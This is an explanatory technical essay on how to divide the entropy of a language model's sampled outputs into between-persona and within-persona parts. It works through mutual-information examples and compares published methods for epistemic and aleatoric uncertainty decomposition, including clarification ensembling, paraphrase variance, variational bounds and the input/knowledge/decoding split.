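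In the second half, the researcher fixes the job as "teacher" and changes only the sampling settings for the letter. Any change in variance then comes from within-persona variation or from decoding, except for any effect the settings have on which kind of teacher is writing. To find out how much extremely improbable tokens contribute, the researcher could compare plain sampling with a mild truncation that removes only those tokens. If truncation makes the letters much less varied, many of their differences came from words that no teacher would be likely to write.

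A high temperature could also produce a nonsense word in place of the job, which would then affect the letter. The researcher can avoid this by reading the probabilities of the three jobs from the network and calculating how often each would appear at each temperature. They would then need only one set of letters per job, generated with plain sampling, and could weight the sets to match each row of the table.

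## Splitting sampled-output uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts

Calculating variance requires a number for each continuation, such as a questionnaire score or average sentence length. Entropy works for any text, and several recent methods split the entropy of a model's answers into two parts. Researchers call one part epistemic, which more information would remove, and the other aleatoric, which would remain. They designed these methods for ambiguous questions and gaps in a model's knowledge, not for personas, and they disagree about which part to call epistemic and which to call aleatoric.

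### The entropy formula

Let Y be the continuation and Z the persona, both for a fixed prompt. The entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The probability that persona z is speaking and writes text y equals both p(z) · p(y | z) and p(y) · p(z | y). Taking logarithms and averaging over both variables gives

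H(Z) + H(Y | Z) = H(Y) + H(Z | Y)

Here H(Y | Z) is the average entropy of the continuation when the persona is known, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the persona that remains after reading the continuation. Rearranging gives the split:

H(Y) = [H(Z) − H(Z | Y)] + H(Y | Z)

The bracketed expression is the mutual information I(Y; Z), which measures how much a continuation reveals about its speaker. It is the between-persona part of the entropy, and H(Y | Z) is the within-persona part.

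For example, personas A and B might be equally likely to be speaking, with A saying yes 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. Yes and no are then equally likely overall, so one answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the persona reduces the entropy to 0.469 bits, which is the within-persona part. The other 0.531 bits are the mutual information between persona and answer, which is the between-persona part. A single speaker who says yes half of the time also produces 1 bit of entropy, but all of it is within-persona.

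The total entropy is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies. The researcher can use the formula to divide the entropy only after specifying the personas, their weights and how each persona answers.

### How the share depends on what is measured

Each persona answers every question independently, so the within-persona part over ten answers is 10 × 0.469, or 4.69 bits. The between-persona part is 0.997 bits, just under the maximum of 1 bit for two equally likely personas. The total is therefore about 5.69 bits, and the between-persona share falls from 53 per cent for one answer to 18 per cent for ten.

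The persona's share of the variance moves in the opposite direction, from 64 per cent for one answer to 95 per cent for the number of yeses in ten. The number of yeses ignores which questions got which answers, so much of each persona's randomness cancels out. The entropy of the full sequence includes every one of those details. The same ten answers can give very different shares, depending on how much detail the researcher keeps:

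| What the researcher records | Total entropy (bits) | Between personas (bits) | Persona's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer in order | 5.69 | 0.997 | 18% |
| The number of yeses | 2.84 | 0.997 | 35% |
| Whether there are at least six yeses | 1.00 | 0.990 | 99% |

So uncertainty about the persona could account for most of the uncertainty in a summary of the texts but not in the texts themselves. A researcher who reports this share also needs to report the length of the continuations and how they were grouped.

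### Clustering answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a popular way of grouping answers in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They wanted a model that sometimes writes "France's capital is Paris" and sometimes "Paris is France's capital" to count as certain. Their method samples several answers to a question and uses a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into the same cluster. The semantic entropy is

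SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of cluster c, which the researcher can estimate from the share of answers in it.

Clustering by meaning groups texts by what they say, not by who is speaking, so an undecided persona that gives different answers across runs ends up with outputs in two clusters. Clustering can't increase the mutual information between text and persona, because the cluster contains no information about the persona that isn't already in the text. If the personas differ only in style, clustering by meaning removes all of that mutual information.

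Semantic entropy also measures only the total, so it needs an additional step to separate A and B from the single noisy speaker.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, supplied such a step for ambiguous questions. A model first writes several clarifications, each of which settles the meaning of the question in a different way. The researcher appends each clarification to the question and samples answers to each version. If C is the clarification and X is the question, then

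H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + H(Y | X, C)

This is the persona formula with clarifications in place of personas. For the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one clarification might specify a team and another a player. If the model always names the Yankees for the first and Yogi Berra for the second, all the entropy comes from differences between clarifications.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, kept this design but replaced the clusters with degrees of similarity, so that "somewhat high" can be closer to "extremely high" than to "moderate". Their spectral method works as follows:

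1. Sample up to ten clarifications and ten answers to each.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding.
3. Calculate the logarithm of the Vendi score for all the answers together, which gives the total.
4. Repeat the calculation for each clarification alone, and average the results to get the within-clarification part.
5. Subtract this from the total to get the part between clarifications.

Walha and colleagues tested whether the part of the uncertainty between clarifications was larger for questions that people had marked as ambiguous. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On 200 real questions from AmbigQA, their spectral method scored 69.2 per cent with the model Phi-4 and 60.4 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick. Clarification ensembling with ordinary clusters scored 63.5 and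 59.5, and semantic entropy scored 53.3 and 46.1. On an artificial set of ambiguous instructions, the spectral method scored about 86 per cent with both models, compared with 75.9 and 69.7 for the best alternatives.

Splitting the entropy therefore reveals ambiguity that the total misses, but the spectral method's advantage on real questions almost disappears with the larger model. The results also depend partly on how well GPT-4o, a third model, identified the possible meanings when it generated the clarifications.

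### Replacing clarifications with personas

A researcher could apply the same procedure to speakers by appending a persona description to the prompt instead of a clarification. They would sample many continuations for each description, weight them by how likely each persona is under the original prompt, and split the entropy into between-persona and within-persona parts. They should sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Walha and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, at which A would say yes 98.8 per cent of the time and the between-persona part for one answer would rise from 0.531 to 0.905 bits.

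The result also depends on the weights. If the original prompt gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, the total is 0.680 bits, of which only 0.211 lie between personas. A researcher who samples both descriptions equally often would still report 0.531 bits between personas, about two and a half times the correct value.

Comparing the pooled, weighted continuations with continuations of the original prompt can reveal this. Under the mixture formula, the two should have the same distribution, but in this example half of the pooled answers are yes, compared with 82 per cent of the original answers.

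But the comparison can miss a worse mistake. Suppose the original prompt always produces one speaker who says yes half the time, and the model can also play A or B when told to. The two descriptions give a between-persona part of 0.531 bits, but the true figure for the original prompt is zero. This error would not show up in one-word answers, so the researcher would have to compare how often pairs of answers agree.

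The same check would catch exaggerated descriptions, like the ones GPT-5-mini responded to so strongly in the survey experiment. If the described version of A said yes 99 per cent of the time and the described version of B 1 per cent, the between-persona part would be 0.919 bits, and pairs of answers would agree 98 per cent of the time instead of 82.

The researcher could choose the weights that make the pooled texts most similar to the originals, but this also requires more than one answer. In the example with the teacher, the programmer and the teenager, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produce an opening "Yes" 71 per cent of the time. Weights of 0.73 for the teacher, 0 for the programmer and 0.27 for the teenager produce the same percentage.

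Changing the weights can't correct for a missing speaker. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) describes a similar limit in a method that uses clarifications to build a set of possible answers to a question. The set can't contain the right answer if the model never sampled it. Over 78 evaluations, the sets contained the right answer for an average of 65 per cent of questions, rising to 74 per cent for questions where a classifier had predicted that the right answer would be among the samples.

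Azizi also warns that a generated clarification may not fully resolve the ambiguity. Similarly, a persona description may not fully identify the speaker, and any remaining uncertainty about the speaker would count as within-persona entropy.

Long continuations are also a problem because no two are likely to be the same. Suppose a researcher samples ten texts for each of ten persona descriptions, and the clustering puts all 100 texts in separate clusters. The estimated total uncertainty is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the estimate within each persona is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The difference is 3.32 bits, the largest possible value for ten personas, and it would be the same if the model had ignored the descriptions. The researcher could shuffle the persona labels among the texts and repeat the calculation to find out how much of an estimate is spurious.

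### Rewording the question

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied a question's wording while keeping its meaning the same. They had a model write paraphrases, sampled answers to each one, and embedded the answers. They then applied the law of total variance to each embedding dimension and summed the results. They treat variation between the average answers to different paraphrases as epistemic, and variation among answers to the same paraphrase as aleatoric.

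Their main test was whether uncertainty predicts which answers are wrong. With 12 answers from GPT-3.5 to one wording of each TriviaQA question, the total variance had an AUROC of 83.5 per cent. Splitting the 12 answers evenly across four wordings raised the AUROC to 87.4 per cent, so an answer to a new wording was more informative than another answer to the same wording.

Cox and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. Paraphrasing raised the base model's AUROC on TriviaQA only from 87.5 to at most 88.1 per cent, but it raised the chat model's from 79.2 to 83.6. With six answers to each of two wordings, the between-wording share was 34 per cent for the base model and 38 per cent for the chat model. They conclude that post-training may make a model more sensitive to wording.

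These shares overstate the effect of wording, because an average of six answers is itself noisy. If wording made no difference, the share would still be about one sixth, or about a half with only two answers per wording. The formula also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, so a question that always gets the same answer has a share of exactly 50 per cent. If the published averages include such questions, a chat model that repeats itself more would appear more sensitive to wording even if it wasn't. This would be consistent with the gap between the two models shrinking to less than a point with two answers per wording, since the share is then about 50 per cent anyway.

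Cox and colleagues' paraphrase-based method can count persona uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on how wording affects which persona is likely. If personas A and B are equally likely under every wording of a question, all of the uncertainty about the speaker falls within each wording, so it counts as aleatoric. If a formal wording favours A and a slangy one favours B, some of it counts as epistemic.

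### Asking another question first

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* tries to measure uncertainty about a hidden variable without listing its possible values. Here, the hidden variable is the rule that connects the examples in a prompt to their labels. The method creates an extra question, has the model generate possible answers to it, and adds each one to the prompt. It then measures the average entropy of the model's answer to the original question.

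This average can't be lower than the true aleatoric part if the additional answer is relevant only because of what it reveals about the hidden variable, because the answer then can't be more informative than the variable itself. Subtracting the average from the total therefore gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

If persona is the hidden variable, the additional question could be another yes-or-no question to A or B. After a yes, the next answer is yes with probability 0.82, and after a no, it is no with probability 0.82. The entropy is 0.680 bits in both cases. The method would give a lower bound of 0.320 bits for the uncertainty between personas, compared with the true 0.531. Two additional answers would raise the bound to 0.411, though the study used only one additional question at a time.

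Researchers can use this method to study personas without writing any descriptions. But Pólya's urn would also score 0.320 bits, so the score could come from a model copying its own answers rather than from uncertainty about who is speaking.

In the study's main test on real questions, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 15 examples from one set of yes-or-no questions and tried to detect questions from a different set. The epistemic estimate did better than total uncertainty in four of the six pairings, but in one of those four its AUROC was still below 50 per cent. In a simulated game in which the model had to find the best of five buttons, choosing by epistemic variance instead of total variance usually reduced losses in the worst runs.

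### Whether persona uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric

These methods use similar formulas but give the parts opposite names. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use the terms in yet another way in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. They define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the network's learned parameters, and count the entropy of the next token as aleatoric. They tracked both kinds through the reasoning that five models wrote before answering maths and logic problems. They could predict whether the final answer would be correct from the shape of the resulting curves, with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

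| Method | What varies between versions | Differences between versions | Variation within a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues | The meaning of the question | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Cox and colleagues | The wording of the question | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition* | The hidden rule behind the examples | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
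| Grünefeld and colleagues | The network's parameters | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

For A and B, the 0.531 bits between personas are aleatoric if persona descriptions replace the clarifications in Hou and colleagues' method, but epistemic if the persona is the hidden variable in the variational method. For Grünefeld and colleagues, the full 1 bit is aleatoric because it remains even when we know the network's parameters exactly. Garces Arias and colleagues use "epistemic" for differences between decoding settings, which adds to the confusion.

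The disagreement is over whether uncertainty counts as epistemic when a more informative prompt could reduce it but a better model couldn't. Walha and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that improving the model can't reduce. By that definition, uncertainty about who wrote an anonymous forum post is aleatoric if the post contains no clues about its author, because even a perfect predictor couldn't identify them. But adding the line "I'm a biology teacher" could remove most of that uncertainty, so anyone who counts the contents of the prompt as information would call it epistemic.

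Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "epistemic" differs from the traditional one. They attribute the uncertainty that remains after clarification to the model's ignorance, because they assume that aleatoric uncertainty comes only from ambiguous questions. That assumption doesn't hold for personas. If someone can't decide between tea and coffee, their answers will vary even when the question is clear and the model knows everything about them. The terms "between personas" and "within personas" avoid these problems, as long as the researcher says what counts as a persona.

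### When the conversation continues

In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the usual definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty contradict each other and lose their meaning in open-ended, interactive tasks. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) take up this objection and add that a fixed pair of scores for each answer can't capture the uncertainty that an underspecified prompt creates over several turns.

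Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint without saying who is sending it. If the chatbot has to write the letter immediately, its uncertainty about the sender looks aleatoric, because nothing in the prompt or the training data could identify the sender. If it can ask the user first, the uncertainty looks epistemic, because one question would remove it. The network's probabilities for the possible senders could be the same in both cases.

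Generating text also complicates the definitions. After one answer from A or B, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the persona remain, and after ten answers only about 0.003 do. If a real person had given the answers, they would be information about that person, and the drop would be an ordinary reduction in epistemic uncertainty. But when the model samples the answers itself, the uncertainty falls without any outside information, because the random draws settle who the speaker is, which was not already determined.

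*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also argues that research on uncertainty should move from single questions to interactive agents. One difficulty it lists is that uncertainty comes from different kinds of entity. An agent's transcript may include a user's messages and the output of software tools as well as the agent's own words, so a researcher studying personas would have to specify whose persona they mean.

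This objection is strong against the labels and giving each answer a single permanent score. It is weaker against the entropy formula, which remains well defined for a given prompt, set of personas and continuation length. A researcher could recalculate the mutual information after each turn to track how quickly the conversation settles on a persona.

### Separating input, knowledge and decoding

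Taparia and colleagues replace the two categories with three, which they call input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. They measure each by changing one thing, collecting five answers and calculating their semantic entropy:

- For input ambiguity, they give the model five paraphrases of a question and use greedy decoding.
- For knowledge gaps, they make five versions of the model by fine-tuning it with different random seeds, again with greedy decoding.
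- For decoding randomness, they sample five answers to the same question, normally at a temperature of 0.7.

They say the three scores overlap and don't add up to a total. For instance, an ambiguous question can also make the sampled answers more varied.

The main test was again whether each score could predict wrong answers. The figures are AUROC values, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Questions and model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
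|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School maths, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| School maths, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On TriviaQA, the input and decoding scores were useful, and combining them helped. The failure rate was 17 per cent when both scores were low and 83 per cent when both were high. The knowledge score was no better than guessing, perhaps because five copies fine-tuned on the same data rarely disagree. On the maths problems, none of the scores worked well.

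The names don't describe the measurements very accurately. The input score measures sensitivity to wording, like the epistemic part in Cox and colleagues' method. If a question has two meanings, every paraphrase could keep both, and greedy decoding might choose the same one each time. The input score would then be zero even though the question is ambiguous.

The decoding score has a similar problem. Gemma 3 27B always named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in a cartoon under greedy decoding, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when it sampled. Ted Cassidy's name came from the network's own probabilities, not from the sampling program, and greedy decoding hid it. Taparia and colleagues accept that deterministic decoding can mask uncertainty, and they found that decoding scores predicted errors much better with random sampling than without it.

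This split has no category for uncertainty about who is speaking. If a prompt leaves speakers A and B equally likely, repeated sampling will produce a mixture of their answers, and the uncertainty about the speaker will count as decoding randomness. It will also raise the input score if different paraphrases favour different speakers, and the knowledge score if fine-tuning with different seeds happens to produce different characters. A high decoding score can therefore come from a mixture of personas or from a single erratic one, and it doesn't show that the decoding procedure caused the variation.

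### Whether answers alone reveal the source

All of these splits require changing the prompt or the model. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling ten answers to the unchanged question, then having a second model read them and attribute their disagreement to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or both.

One of their examples is the question of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The model sometimes answers Arthur Meighen, explaining that he took office in July, and sometimes Robert Borden, explaining that he served until July. The explanations, unlike the names alone, show that the model has the facts but interprets "in 1920" in different ways.

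To test the labels, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell. If a question really was ambiguous, clarification should help more than if the model lacked knowledge. They tested only questions that had produced varied answers. On AmbigQA, the fall was:

| Model | Ambiguous question | Both | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
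| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |

They predicted this order, and it was the same on a set of school science questions. But clarification also substantially reduced the entropy for questions that supposedly involved only missing knowledge. Nan and colleagues suggest that clarification helps the model understand those questions too. Some of the drop would probably have happened without clarification, because they selected questions whose first ten answers were unusually varied, and another ten answers to the same questions would tend to be less varied.

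In a second test, Nan and colleagues had the auxiliary model name the missing fact, looked it up on the web, and added the result to the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on a selection of difficult physics questions rose from 30 to 72 per cent. The diagnosis was evidently useful, but a relevant passage might help even if the missing fact hadn't caused the answers to vary. They acknowledge that they had no correct labels for checking the diagnoses directly.

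Their method would need changes before it could identify speakers. They tell the second model that all ten answers come from one fictional character called Tom, which they expect will help it judge the answers impartially. In a study of personas, this would assume that the answers share a speaker, which is what the study is meant to test. The second model should instead decide whether one person or several wrote the answers, without being told which to expect.

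Unlike Nan and colleagues, a researcher studying personas could create test cases with known answers. Half the cases would contain ten continuations from one assigned persona, and half would contain one continuation from each of ten personas. All the texts should share a topic and length. Some of the personas should differ only slightly, because models often exaggerate the traits in a description, and a judge that can distinguish ten caricatures might still miss the subtler differences among the speakers that an ordinary prompt allows.
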